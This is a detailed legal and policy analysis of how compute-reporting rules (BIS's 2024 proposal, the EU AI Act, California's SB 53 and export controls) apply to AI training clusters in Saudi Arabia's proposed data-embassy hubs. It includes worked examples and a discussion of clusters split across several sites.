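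Congress wrote a fuller test when it amended the Civil Rights Act after the Dhahran case. The amendment presumes that an American employer is responsible for discrimination by a foreign company it controls, and it judges control by four factors: linked operations, common management, central control of labour relations, and common ownership or financial control. It also excuses an employer when compliance would break the law of the country where the workplace is. That exception would be awkward to apply in a data zone, since the host's law and the guest's could differ on whether compliance is legal.

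### Duties that follow the chips or the market

The presumption against extraterritoriality does not limit American export controls, because Congress explicitly applied them abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, whether by Americans or foreigners. Nvidia's advanced chips are subject to these rules even if a Taiwanese factory makes them and ships them straight to Riyadh, because the factory uses American technology. If the Indian company sold 5,000 of its chips to the tenant of the next hall, it might need BIS's permission, even though the seller, the buyer and the chips would all be in Saudi Arabia.

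India and Saudi Arabia cannot remove this duty by agreeing that Indian law governs the hall. They could make it harder to enforce, for example by keeping American inspectors out, but BIS could then refuse to license the next shipment. For a company that expects to replace its chips every few years, that threat is probably more effective than a fine.

The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who keeps the technical documentation and gives it to the AI Office on request. South Korea's AI Basic Act also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. The Indian company would have to notify the EU about a model it trained near Riyadh and sold in France, just as if it had trained the model in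 Bangalore.

Market rules depend on a decision that a company may not have made when training starts. The EU's duty falls on a "provider", which the Act defines as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. The likelier reading is that a company planning to sell its model in Europe should notify without waiting for the release, because the two-week deadline can start before training ends. Read literally, though, the definition excludes a company that has not yet offered its model in Europe. A company that trains a model only for customers in India does not have to notify the EU at that stage. If it later decides to enter the European market, the Commission will hear about the run after it has finished.

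### What Saudi Arabia keeps under the draft Hub Law

The draft Global AI Hub Law makes commitments to foreign governments and operators but also reserves powers for Saudi Arabia. Al Tamimi & Company's article-by-article summary shows where these powers lie. Articles 3 and 4 cover Private Hubs, which a foreign government runs for itself. According to Pinsent Masons, the guest state receives "appropriate immunities and privileges" for its staff, premises, communications, data and technology, to the extent set by the bilateral agreement. Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* adds that the data are inviolable, meaning Saudi officials may not search or seize them.

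In return, the guest state must run the hub in a way that is compatible with the draft law and international law and does not compromise the Kingdom's infrastructure or digital goals. The draft's stated purpose also limits hubs to "peaceful purposes and uses". Saudi authorities may enter in an emergency such as a fire. The law firms' summaries mention no duty to tell Saudi officials how many chips the hub contains or what those chips are used to train.

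Articles 5 and 6 give the Kingdom more room to require reporting from Extended Hubs, the kind the Indian company would want. Reed Smith explain that the operator and the guest state must each sign an agreement with the "Competent Authority", the Saudi body that will administer the law. The authority could make a quarterly count of chips a condition of signing without new legislation. The operator's bargaining position is weakest at that point, because it has no hub until the authority approves one. The regulator's notice, CST (2025), describes Extended Hubs as aimed at major AI and cloud companies, further evidence that a private company training a commercial model would qualify.

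According to Al Tamimi & Company, the rules for Private Hubs also apply to Extended Hubs unless the parties agree otherwise. That seems to give the Indian company's hall the same protection from entry, but CMS found the wording on privileges much less clear for Extended Hubs than for Private Hubs. An operator that relies on immunity to refuse a Saudi request for information should get that immunity written into the agreement.

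Articles 7 and 8, on Virtual Hubs, divide power by subject and place customer content under the "exclusive jurisdiction" of the foreign state's courts and authorities. Saudi Arabia keeps a right to "take action" if it reasonably considers that hosting or processing the content could amount to a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state. That right would cover a model trained to attack another country's power grid, but officials could use it only if they found out about the model. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) says the Kingdom keeps "emergency and oversight rights" where national interests are at risk, which suggests more than a power to react. The summaries do not make clear whether officials could use the right to ask routine questions.

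O'Connell also writes that the foreign state's courts and authorities may order the production, disclosure or preservation of customer content, and that Saudi authorities will help enforce final and executable orders from its courts. Suppose an Indian customer trains a model in a Virtual Hub and an Indian ministry wants to know how much computation it used. The ministry could issue an order itself, but if the Saudi provider refused to comply, the ministry would probably need a final court judgment before Saudi officials helped, and the run might have been over for a year by then.

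The order would also have to concern customer content, such as training data and model weights. Billing records, which show how many chips the customer used and for how long, look more like the provider's own business records. The ministry might therefore obtain the number of parameters and training tokens but not the chip-hours. It could still estimate the total training compute from the parameters and tokens, but it could not check that estimate against the chip-hours.

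Article 9 lets the Council of Ministers end an arrangement to protect the Kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations cease. The threat of termination may persuade an operator to answer questions, but termination itself is a poor way to get information. The legal protections continue for a period after termination so that users can move their data. For a Private or Extended Hub, the bilateral agreement sets that period. For other cases, Reed Smith gives "up to 120 days", while Pinsent Masons gives 120 days or longer. After receiving notice to leave, a developer in the hall near Riyadh could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 120 days.

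Under Article 10, the Competent Authority also monitors compliance with standards on data security, privacy and lawful conduct, but the list does not include compute. The draft also provides that nothing in it may be read as prejudicing the Kingdom's safety, national security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty. Saudi officials could cite that clause to justify almost any demand for information. The clause would carry less weight against a guest state, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. The bilateral agreement is therefore a better guide to what a guest must disclose.

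Saudi Arabia's communications ministry (MCIT) already presents the law as available. Its investor brochure, *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026), offers governments and private operators hubs with "full sovereignty and diplomatic immunity". A footnote adds that law-enforcement jurisdiction follows the guest state, in line with bilateral agreements. The brochure is dated August on one cover page and June on another, and it gives no date of enactment for the law. According to Reed Smith, the law takes effect sixty days after its publication in the official gazette. Until someone finds that publication, the catalogue is best read as a statement of what the ministry intends to offer.

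### How the Estonia–Luxembourg agreement compares

Estonia's 2017 agreement with Luxembourg protects the room that houses its "data embassy" but does not replace the law that applies there. The agreement has the same exception for emergency entry as the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations. The 1961 convention on embassies has no such exception, so on this point the "data embassy" has only the weaker protection of a consulate.

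Immunity does not exempt Estonia from Luxembourg's statutes, which still apply in the room unless the agreement displaces them. If Luxembourg required every owner of a computing cluster to report its capacity, Estonia might well owe a report, but Luxembourg's officials could not enter the room to count the machines or seize them to enforce the duty. They probably could not obtain Estonia's usage logs either, since those would be protected as part of its state archives.

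People have less protection than in a Saudi Private Hub, where the guest's staff may be entirely immune from the court. The agreement gives nobody personal immunity, so a Luxembourg court could in principle question a technician who had worked in the room, as long as the questions did not require disclosing the archives. Luxembourg could also ask the company that runs the building about its own records, such as how much electricity the room uses.

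Luxembourg can still impose a reporting duty but gives up most of the means to enforce it inside the room. In a Virtual Hub, Saudi Arabia gives up authority over the customer's data, but the provider is still incorporated in the Kingdom and has staff and assets that Saudi courts can reach. A Private Hub would leave Saudi Arabia with the least control, because the guest state's own law would apply and the guest state would have immunity.

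### What a host can learn at the edge of a zone

A host state can learn about a cluster without entering the hub that contains it. The operator needs land, a building, electricity, water and imported chips, and must ask Saudi authorities for most of these before the hub exists. MCIT's catalogue lists the timings for investors, with less than two months for land allocation, two months for a building permit after the operator submits its masterplan, and 11 weeks for a separate approval to connect to treated water. It also advertises 15 working days from a licence application to the start of data-centre services.

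Imports are the most useful of these for counting chips. The ministry offers zero customs duty on GPUs for "qualifying" data-centre investments. To grant the waiver, officials would presumably have to know what the investor is importing, and they could learn more about a cluster from an invoice for 20,000 GPUs than from its electricity bill. If the waiver also required the importer to declare the chip model and the intended data hall, the Kingdom would get most of the information in a capacity report without needing any legal authority inside the hub.

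The records would become less reliable over time because they show what an operator installed at the start. Chips can later move between halls in the same building without crossing a border or needing more power. If an operator buys a chip from another company in Saudi Arabia, the chip might never appear in the operator's customs records. Electricity use would show a large change, but not whether the operator had added chips or was running the existing ones at a higher load.

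Several agencies would also hold the records. The ministry's AI Office is the single point of contact for investors and could combine their applications, but the Competent Authority would keep the register of hubs. If the two are separate bodies and do not share files, neither will have records showing both that a hub operates under Indian law and that someone imported 20,000 GPUs.

An operator that also wants government financing has to disclose more. The catalogue includes a promise to assess financing applications within four months of receiving all the required information, and it lists other incentives that are offered deal by deal. A lender would reasonably ask for the number of chips, their cost and the expected customers. The Indian company could avoid these questions by paying for everything itself, but it would still have to request a power connection.

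### Points that the Saudi draft leaves open

The summaries do not make clear whether guest law governs the machines in a Private or Extended Hub or only what happens on them. Reed Smith describes a Private Hub as operating strictly under the guest's laws, which suggests that those laws cover everything in the room. Clyde & Co writes that the guest's laws govern "the data and services" in these hubs, on the terms of the bilateral agreement. If that is exact, the hardware stays under Saudi law, and the Kingdom could require a count of chips in an Extended Hub while India regulated the training. The broader reading better fits the ministry's promise of full sovereignty, but Clyde & Co's wording is closer to how a lawyer would expect the draft to define its scope. The narrower reading would need to be confirmed against the official Arabic text and the bilateral agreement.

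It is equally uncertain when a guest state's immunity for its technology begins. If it begins once the machines are inside the hub, Saudi customs officers could require a full declaration at the port. If it covers a government's equipment from arrival, much as embassies receive customs privileges for their official supplies, Saudi Arabia might have to admit sealed crates for a Private Hub with little information about them. An Extended Hub's private operator has a weaker claim to that treatment, and if it applied for the duty waiver, it would be choosing to disclose its imports anyway.

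It is also unclear whether the existing duty to register as a data-centre service provider applies to an Extended Hub's operator. The operator could be required to register with the Communications, Space and Technology Commission because it provides services from a site in the Kingdom, or the Competent Authority's approval could be read as replacing registration for anything inside the hub. The draft's rule that operators remain under Saudi law outside the hub favours the second reading, since the rule would have little purpose if ordinary Saudi rules also applied inside. A cautious operator would register anyway, or ask the commission to confirm in writing that it need not.

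## Four clusters worked through: guest, host, both or neither

Suppose Saudi Arabia enacted its draft Hub Law unchanged, and companies and governments built four equally large clusters in the kinds of hub it provides for. Judging each cluster under both BIS's 2024 proposal and the law of December 2026 gives eight results. The guest state would get a report in five of them and Saudi Arabia, the host, in none. The guest would learn about the cluster itself in only one of those five. In the other four, it would hear only from the developer of a model trained there.

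Each cluster has 60,000 chips of the type assumed for the hall near Riyadh, all in one building hall and connected by 400 Gbit/s links. Its capacity is 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, 1.5 times the old US threshold. On each cluster, a developer trains one model for 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation, which takes about 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The run passes the European threshold on its third day and 10²⁶ FLOP on its 23rd. The American companies in the examples are headquartered in California, earn more than $500 million a year and do not sell these models in Europe. No customer has a Chinese parent company.

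A filing counts as a report only if a rule requires it because of how much computing power the cluster has or the training run uses. The Saudi register of hubs doesn't count because, according to Middle East Briefing, all hubs must register, whatever their size. If the register did count, every "guest" would become "both" and every "neither" would become "host".

### An American branch in an Extended Hub

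In the first example, the Saudi branch of a Californian company owns the chips and runs them in an Extended Hub, with the United States as guest. The draft seems to allow this, because Middle East Briefing describes the operator of an Extended Hub as either local or foreign.

Under the 2024 proposal, the company would have to report the cluster and the run separately to BIS, because the definition of a covered U.S. person contains the words "(including foreign branches)". If the company planned to switch the cluster on in March and start training in April, it would have to list both in its notice of the previous 15 October, because each notice covers plans for the next six months.

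If the chips moved to a Saudi-incorporated subsidiary, BIS would no longer receive the cluster report. It would also lose the training run report if the subsidiary's own staff trained the model. Even if the chips stay with the branch, it is unsettled whether the Defense Production Act covers hardware abroad.

The company would owe no cluster report under the law as of December 2026, since neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia has a published capacity threshold for owners. The chips' exporter would need a licence, but it would need the same one for a much smaller shipment, so the application is not a report on a large cluster. However, if the branch rented more than 300 of its 60,000 chips (0.5 per cent) to a company with a Chinese parent, a new licence would be required and BIS would have to be told how the hall was being used.

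The run would still require the company to send California its summaries of catastrophic risk in December 2026, because the state's SB 53 sets no condition on where the machines are. California is part of the guest state, so the result is "guest". California's courts presume that the state's laws do not apply outside California. That presumption should matter little to a company that assesses its risks and files its summaries in California, though no court has ruled on this.

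Federal officials would not get another chance to learn about the model when it left the hub. The AI Diffusion Rule had put an export control on the weights of some advanced models. According to Holland & Knight, BIS removed that control in November 2026 along with the rest of the rule, which it had never enforced.

### When both states ask about the same hall

Of the four clusters, the American branch's is the most likely to be reported to both states. The Saudi Competent Authority must approve an Extended Hub's operator, and it could require a capacity figure as a condition. If it did, the result under the 2024 proposal would change from "guest" to "both", and the two governments could receive very different numbers for the same hall.

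Suppose the hall also has 6,000 chips that answer customers' questions. They connect to one another and to the training machines at 200 Gbit/s.

| Definition | Chips it counts | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **BIS proposal, at 16 bits** | 60,000, on links above 300 Gbit/s | 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| **BIS proposal, at 8 bits** | The same 60,000 | 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| **Saudi condition copied from the 2023 US order, at 8 bits** | 66,000, on links above 100 Gbit/s | 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
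| **Saudi condition covering every installed chip, at 4 bits** | 66,000 | 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

The company could have reported both the first and last figures honestly, even though an official comparing them might suspect it of hiding more than three-quarters of its machines from Washington. Most of the gap comes from the number format, and the 6,000 extra chips add only a tenth. An official could see this quickly if each government also asked for the number and model of the chips.

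BIS's proposal also covers clusters that a company plans to acquire within six months, whereas a Saudi condition might cover only installed machines. If the branch had ordered another 50,000 chips for a separate cluster in the spring, BIS would know about them in January and Saudi Arabia might not.

Two correct reports on the same training run can also give different compute totals. Suppose the company used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in Virginia to generate private training data, then decided to sell the model in Europe. If BIS asked about the run near Riyadh, the company would report 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would report 4.7 × 10²⁶ to the European Commission, which counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Dividing the Commission's figure by the cluster's speed would give a run of about 103 days, but the real one lasted 90.

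### A Saudi joint venture with an American tenant

In the second example, the hub and the machines are the same, but a joint venture incorporated in Saudi Arabia owns and operates them. An American developer rents all 60,000 chips for its 90-day run.

The joint venture would not have to report to BIS under the 2024 proposal because it is not organised under American law. The proposal has no ownership test, so this holds whether Americans own 10 per cent of its shares or 90. The developer is a covered U.S. person and would be "conducting" a run above 10²⁶ operations, so it would have to report the run. BIS would therefore learn about the run, but nobody would have to report the machines used for it.

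The developer could have trouble answering BIS's questions. The proposal requires BIS to ask about the physical protection of the training process, but the joint venture controls the doors, guards and cameras, and BIS could not use the rule to question it directly. The developer would need a rental contract that entitles it to the security details and lets it pass them to BIS.

It is less clear whether the developer must also report the cluster. As printed in the Federal Register, the proposal covers "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. Acquiring already includes buying, and developing includes building, so coming into possession presumably covers something else, most likely leasing. A tenant that took over the hall, controlled access to it and brought in its own staff would probably have to report. It would be odd, though, to say that a customer who logs in from California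 has come into possession of machines in Saudi Arabia. BIS also explained that it wanted to hear from companies that "have the computing hardware necessary" to develop advanced models, a description that doesn't fit a customer with only remote access well.

So the rental terms matter more than the rent or the length of the run. Even a tenant with the keys would have a reportable cluster only if it leased more than 40,000 of the chips, with performance measured at 16-bit precision.

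Under the law of December 2026, the developer would again file its risk summaries in California, and no owner or tenant would report the machines. SB 53 counts the operations used to train the model, whether the developer owns or rents the chips. If the developer stopped after 21 days, it would have used about 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is too little for the run by itself to bring it under SB 53.

Saudi Arabia would have a better chance of imposing a duty on the joint venture than on the American branch, but lawyers and journalists describe the joint venture's legal position differently. Computer Weekly writes that operators would answer only to the laws of their home nations. The joint venture's home is Saudi Arabia, so on that wording it might get no exemption from Saudi law. Middle East Briefing instead describes the data as falling under the guest's law, while the operator manages the infrastructure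 under an agreement with the regulator. On either account, Saudi Arabia could plausibly require the joint venture to count its chips, but it has not passed a rule that does so.

The arrangement would also put the United States in the odd position of answering to Saudi Arabia for a Saudi company's conduct, because guest countries must ensure their operators' compliance, according to Al Tamimi & Company. American officials could reasonably ask for access to the joint venture's records before signing, and they could learn the cluster's capacity from those records without a reporting rule.

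### A Virtual Hub under French law

In the third example, a Saudi provider owns the cluster and runs it as a Virtual Hub. A French company rents the whole cluster, and Saudi Arabia has approved France as the Designated Foreign State.

Neither company is a covered U.S. person, so neither would have to report to BIS under the 2024 proposal. The proposal's language on foreign branches could never apply to the provider of a Virtual Hub, because the draft Hub Law requires the provider to be incorporated in Saudi Arabia. An American cloud company would have to set up a Saudi subsidiary to offer this kind of hub, and that would take the cluster outside BIS's definition even if the company was not trying to avoid reporting.

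A Virtual Hub can also have several guest states at once, because each customer's content is governed by the law of that customer's country. Suppose a French, an Indian and an American company each rented 20,000 of the chips. The American company's 90-day run would use about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would have to notify BIS, and the result for that customer would be "guest". The French and Indian companies would not have to notify BIS of identical runs on the same cluster.

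In December 2026 the French company would have to notify the European Commission, because it plans to sell the model in Europe and the run exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. This counts as "guest" because the AI Act is part of the law that applies in France. But the notice would not go to the French government, so officials in Paris might not know about the run.

If the French company intended the model only for customers in India, it would have no duty to notify, unless a court held that the clause on French law made the AI Act apply even without a European sale.

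Nobody would report the machines to France or the EU, because the EU's energy rules cover only data centres inside member states. France could still obtain some records on request, since Middle East Briefing says that Virtual Hub operators would have to keep detailed records and support enforcement requests from the foreign authorities. But an official would have to know that a run took place before asking for its records, and a report would have provided that information.

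### A government's own model in a Private Hub

In the last example, the Indian government owns the cluster and trains a model for its own ministries in a Private Hub. A report to the guest would go from one Indian ministry to another, about a project the government had already paid for, and no other state would learn anything from it. India could still order its ministries to report, which might be sensible if the defence ministry were training a model without the knowledge of officials responsible for AI safety.

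BIS's 2024 proposal defines "company" broadly, to include any organised group of people, commercial or not. An Indian ministry would still have no duty to report under it, because that duty applies only to covered U.S. persons.

The answer changes if the ministry hires an American company to train the model. The contractor would be conducting the run and would have to report it to the United States, which is neither guest nor host. Any immunity Saudi Arabia gave the hub's staff would protect them only from Saudi authorities, so the contractor could not use it against BIS. The proposal has no exception for secret work for a foreign government. An American company would have to warn its client about the reporting requirement before signing, and some clients would probably look for a contractor from another country.

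If the United States were the guest, the result might be "guest" if a contractor ran the cluster. Private contractors run most of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, and a contractor running a cluster for the department in a Private Hub would be a covered U.S. person with a cluster to report. The answer is less clear if department staff ran the cluster themselves, because it is doubtful that BIS meant "entity organized under the laws of the United States" to include a federal department. The Departments of Energy and Commerce could settle that question between themselves.

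Saudi Arabia would have less power to find out about this cluster than about the other three, though its negotiators could ask for a capacity figure in the bilateral agreement. It would have another chance to ask if India rented a quarter of the chips to an Indian start-up. A Private Hub is for the guest government's sole use, so the start-up's share would have to become an Extended Hub or be moved out. If it became an Extended Hub, the Competent Authority could require a chip count as a condition of approving the hub's operator.

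None of the reporting duties in force in December 2026 would apply either. The AI Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, so the Indian government would have to notify the Commission if it released the model in Europe. But a model that stays inside Indian ministries is not on any market. If the guest were an EU state that released its model in Europe, the result would be "guest".

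The United States would learn some information from the chips' export licence. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if the data centre refuses to name its customers. A government that is the only user can simply name itself, so secrecy about the model need not prevent the sale.

A guest such as Iraq or Lebanon would be a harder case, because Katten lists both as restricted countries. The data-centre licence of November 2026 depends on supplying a "company" headquartered in a restricted country, and a ministry is not ordinarily called a company, though BIS could well read the word more broadly. This question matters little in Saudi Arabia, where exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anyway.

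### The eight results

Each result in the table assumes the facts given above, with no Saudi capacity condition in the hub agreement.

| Cluster | Law | Result | Deciding clause | Fact that would reverse it | Unsettled reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **American branch, Extended Hub** | 2024 proposal | **Guest** (cluster and run) | "Including foreign branches" | A Saudi subsidiary owns the chips and conducts the run | Whether the Defense Production Act covers hardware abroad |
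| **American branch, Extended Hub** | December 2026 | **Guest** (run only, to California) | SB 53's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million | The company's revenue is below $500 million, which ends the regular risk summaries | Whether SB 53 covers training abroad |
| **Saudi joint venture, American tenant** | 2024 proposal | **Guest** (run only) | "Conducting any AI model training run" | The developer is not a covered U.S. person | Whether a tenant comes "into possession" of the cluster |
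| **Saudi joint venture, American tenant** | December 2026 | **Guest** (run only, to California) | SB 53's thresholds | The developer stops after 21 days | Whether SB 53 covers training abroad |
| **Virtual Hub, French customer** | 2024 proposal | **Neither** | Definition of a covered U.S. person | The customer is American, with US law designated | None |
| **Virtual Hub, French customer** | December 2026 | **Guest** (run only, to the EU) | AI Act, Article 52 | The customer does not sell the model in Europe | Whether French law brings in the AI Act without a European sale |
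| **Indian government, Private Hub** | 2024 proposal | **Neither** | Definition of a covered U.S. person | The guest is the United States and a contractor runs the cluster | None |
| **Indian government, Private Hub** | December 2026 | **Neither** | AI Act's definition of a provider | The guest is an EU state and releases the model in Europe | None |

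## How to treat capacity split between a zone and other sites

Suppose a Californian company has two sites, each with 24,000 chips of the kind assumed for the hall near Riyadh. One is an Extended Hub in Saudi Arabia, which the company runs through its Saudi branch with the United States as guest. The other is an ordinary data centre in Virginia. Each site has a capacity of 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, below the old American cluster threshold of 10²⁰, but their combined capacity of 1.2 × 10²⁰ exceeds it.

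Under the 2023 order, the company would not have had to report either site, however fast the link between them, because machines counted as one cluster only if they were in a single data centre. BIS left that condition out of its 2024 proposal. Under the proposal, if a link faster than 300 Gbit/s joined the sites, the company would have one cluster above the threshold and would have to notify BIS. Without such a link, each site would be a separate cluster below the threshold, and the company would not have to notify BIS.

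Officials should settle the number format before they consider how capacity is split. At 8-bit precision, which is the better reading of both American texts, each site would reach 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s by itself, so the split would not matter. The example uses 16-bit precision so that it does.

The split matters much less for a training-compute threshold. If the company trains one model on both sites at 35 per cent utilisation, the chips perform 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The run passes the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in under three days and 10²⁶ in about 28. Because the company is a covered U.S. person, the 2024 proposal would require it to report the run regardless of how the sites are networked.

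A run that passes that threshold must be reported only if its developer is covered. An Indian company with the same chips in a Saudi hub and in Bangalore would pass 10²⁶ FLOP on the same day but would not have to report to BIS. The Californian company would also have nothing to report if it trained a separate model at each site for 50 days, because each run would use about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A host state faces a further difficulty because its rules usually cover only what is on its own territory. If Saudi Arabia set a threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s for data centres in the Kingdom, its officials would count only the 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in the hub, even if a cable linked it to machines in Virginia, unless the rule included capacity abroad.

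### What "transitively connected" means

Machines are transitively connected if a chain of fast enough links runs from one to another, even if no cable joins them directly. A definition of a cluster needs to include these indirect connections because servers connect to each other through layers of switches. If a rule counted only direct links, no ordinary data centre would contain a large cluster.

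The slowest link sets the speed of the whole chain. If both of the company's sites use 400 Gbit/s links internally but a 200 Gbit/s line joins them, the chain breaks at that line and the sites count as two clusters under the proposal.

The U.S. Department of Commerce did not define "transitively connected" in the proposal. It defined a large-scale computing cluster only as one that meets the technical thresholds, which use the same undefined term. Several questions about the two sites therefore have no clear answer.

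The proposal refers to "data center networking", which could mean the equipment inside a data centre or any network that joins data-centre machines. Under the narrow meaning, a long-distance line doesn't count, so the two sites can never be one cluster. The broad meaning is more likely, because the narrow one would bring back the single-site condition that BIS had left out.

It is also unclear whether 300 Gbit/s is the speed of the line or the speed available to each machine. If each server holds eight chips, the company has 3,000 servers at each site, and a 400 Gbit/s line shared among them gives each about 0.13 Gbit/s. Read literally, the proposal still treats the sites as one cluster, since every link in the chain is faster than 300 Gbit/s. If the figure applies to each machine, the line between the sites would have to carry 900,000 Gbit/s for them to count as one cluster. BIS probably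 meant the speed per machine, because 400 Gbit/s was a common speed for a single network port in AI servers in 2024, but a company would have to plan for the literal reading.

Long-distance connections also usually consist of many channels. Ten 100 Gbit/s channels together carry 1,000 Gbit/s, although none alone exceeds the proposal's threshold of 300 Gbit/s. The proposal applies that threshold to the "networking", which suggests that officials should add the channels together.

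The literal reading sets no obvious limit on how far a cluster extends. Large cloud companies join their data centres around the world with private networks much faster than 300 Gbit/s, so each would have a single worldwide cluster, and officials could not use the capacity figure to learn where anyone could train a model. Where two companies' networks meet, a cluster could even include both companies' machines, though neither company possesses the other's.

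BIS almost certainly did not intend that, and the text can be read in a way that avoids it. The threshold applies to a theoretical maximum "for AI training", so an official could argue that machines add to that maximum only if their connection is good enough for them to train together. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the legal result depend on an engineering question whose answer changes from year to year.

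The last difficulty is when the company must report a plan to link its sites. Suppose it has run both sites separately for two years and plans to join them with a fast line in June. It buys no chips, but connecting existing machines fits the ordinary meaning of "developing" a cluster. On that reading, it would have to include the link in its 15 January notice.

### Whether two sites can train one model

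In ordinary training, groups of chips hold copies of the same model and work on different data. After each step, which typically takes a few seconds at most, the groups average their updates to the model and apply the result to every copy. When the groups are in different buildings, the data for this averaging has to travel over the network link between them.

For a model with 400 billion parameters, at 16 bits per parameter, each site would have to send 800 gigabytes to the other after every step. Over a 300 Gbit/s line that would take 21 seconds, during which the chips would be mostly idle. If the step itself takes two seconds, the 28-day run would take almost eleven months.

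A line of 32,000 Gbit/s would cut the exchange to 0.2 seconds and the delay to about 10 per cent. Two fibre pairs in a recent transatlantic cable carry roughly that much, so a large cloud company could obtain such a line, though not cheaply or quickly. Distance matters less, because light takes only a little over 50 milliseconds to travel through fibre from Riyadh to Virginia, a small part of a two-second step. Some other exchanges within a step are far more sensitive to delay, so developers keep those inside one site.

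BIS's figure is therefore a poor threshold for separating sites. A connection just above 300 Gbit/s would legally join the company's two sites but be about a hundred times too slow for them to train together efficiently by the ordinary method.

Developers with better networks have trained this way for years. Google's Gemini team (2023) reported in *Gemini* that it trained its largest model on chips in several data centres, with the usual averaging after every step. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres. Neither company published how much this slowed training. In November 2025 Microsoft described a dedicated network joining its new AI site in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, so that machines at both sites could work on the same job.

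Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026), a report from a supercomputing conference, describes routers, switching chips and optical parts that Cisco and Marvell are developing for clusters spread over several regions. Google's Virgo network, introduced earlier in 2026, is meant to let the company treat a whole campus as a single system. The article's reason for these projects is that one site may not have enough power, cooling or floor space for more than 100,000 chips. It also warns that long network links cause delays and congestion, and that chips are gaining speed faster than the networks between them.

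#### Methods that need less communication

Another approach is to have the sites exchange data less often. In *DiLoCo*, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) had each group of chips train its own copy of the model for several hundred steps. The groups then averaged their changes from the common starting point and resumed training from the result. With eight groups and 500 steps between exchanges, the finished models were as good as ordinarily trained ones. The largest had only 400 million parameters, a thousandth of the size assumed here.

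If the method worked as well for the Californian company, its two sites would exchange data about every 1,000 seconds. Each exchange would take 21 seconds over a 300 Gbit/s line, adding about 2 per cent to the length of the run. A 100 Gbit/s line would add about 6 per cent. The company could then train one model on 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s of capacity, while the 2024 proposal would still treat its sites as two clusters, neither of them reportable.

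The main uncertainty is whether the method works at that size. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Zachary Charles and colleagues at Google, 2025) reports tests of DiLoCo on models of up to 10 billion parameters, in which it performed better relative to ordinary training as models grew. In 2026, Google DeepMind reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over lines of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Both results come from the method's own developers, and the models are small compared with those of the companies that reporting rules target.

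Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for distributed training, trained its 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 model (2024) on machines from 30 providers on three continents. The chips spent 83 to 96 per cent of the time computing and the rest communicating. At six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the American threshold.

The research group Epoch AI reached a similar figure for the field in late 2025, estimating that the largest training runs over the open internet were about a thousand times smaller than those of the leading developers. It was much more favourable about large sites with dedicated lines, concluding in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) that a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run over about two dozen of them. The company's two sites would need about a hundredth of that power,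 and they are much more like Epoch's dedicated sites than a collection of volunteers' machines.

Reinforcement learning is easier to split between sites than pre-training. One site can generate the model's attempts at a task while the other learns from them. The attempts are mostly text, which takes up little space, and the learning site only has to send back updated weights occasionally. At 100 Gbit/s, sending the weights of the assumed model would take about a minute. Prime Intellect used an arrangement of this kind in 2025 for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. As developers spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning, a network speed threshold set for pre-training will miss more of the sites that work together.

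#### What the delay costs

A 10 per cent delay on the company's 28-day run would tie up 48,000 chips for nearly three extra days, or 3.2 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, that is about $10 million. The quarterly reports that BIS proposed would have taken each company roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. A private company would hardly pay $10 million to avoid that, so when officials find a run split between two sites, a shortage of electricity is a much more likely explanation than an attempt to stay under the reporting threshold. This reasoning does not apply to a government that wants to keep its capacity secret, and the operator in a data zone may be a government.

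### Four ways of dividing capacity or training

Companies may divide capacity or training among sites, parts of one building, owners or successive runs. These divisions affect different thresholds, and companies make all of them for reasons unrelated to reporting.

| What is divided | Threshold affected | Ordinary reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Sites** | Cluster capacity | Limited power, cooling or land; being near customers |
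| **Parts of one building** | Cluster capacity, if the count stops at the zone's boundary | Customers who need different governing laws; expansion in stages |
| **Owners** | Cluster capacity; also training compute, if the developer changes | Separate loans for each site; a host's demand for a local company |
| **Successive runs** | Training compute | Maintenance, testing, new chips, later improvement of a model |

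A rule that depends on motive would be hard to apply, because an innocent company and an evasive one can produce identical records. Officials can more easily decide whether the rule adds the parts together. In this section, "split" describes any cluster or run divided between a zone and other sites, whatever the owner's intent.

#### Parts of one building

Suppose the Californian company had put all 48,000 chips in one building near Riyadh, half in a hub under American law and half in an ordinary hall under Saudi law. The 2023 order would have counted both halves if links above 100 Gbit/s joined them, because they would be in a single data centre. The law governing each room was irrelevant under the order.

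If Saudi Arabia attached a capacity condition only to its approval of the hub, the condition would count the 24,000 chips there but none in the hall next door. A short, cheap cable through the shared wall could connect the machines in both halls at full network speed. Two halls can become one cluster in days or weeks, while two sites in different countries may need months to obtain a suitable line. Officials therefore have more reason to count neighbouring halls together than distant sites, even when the halls have separate networks today.

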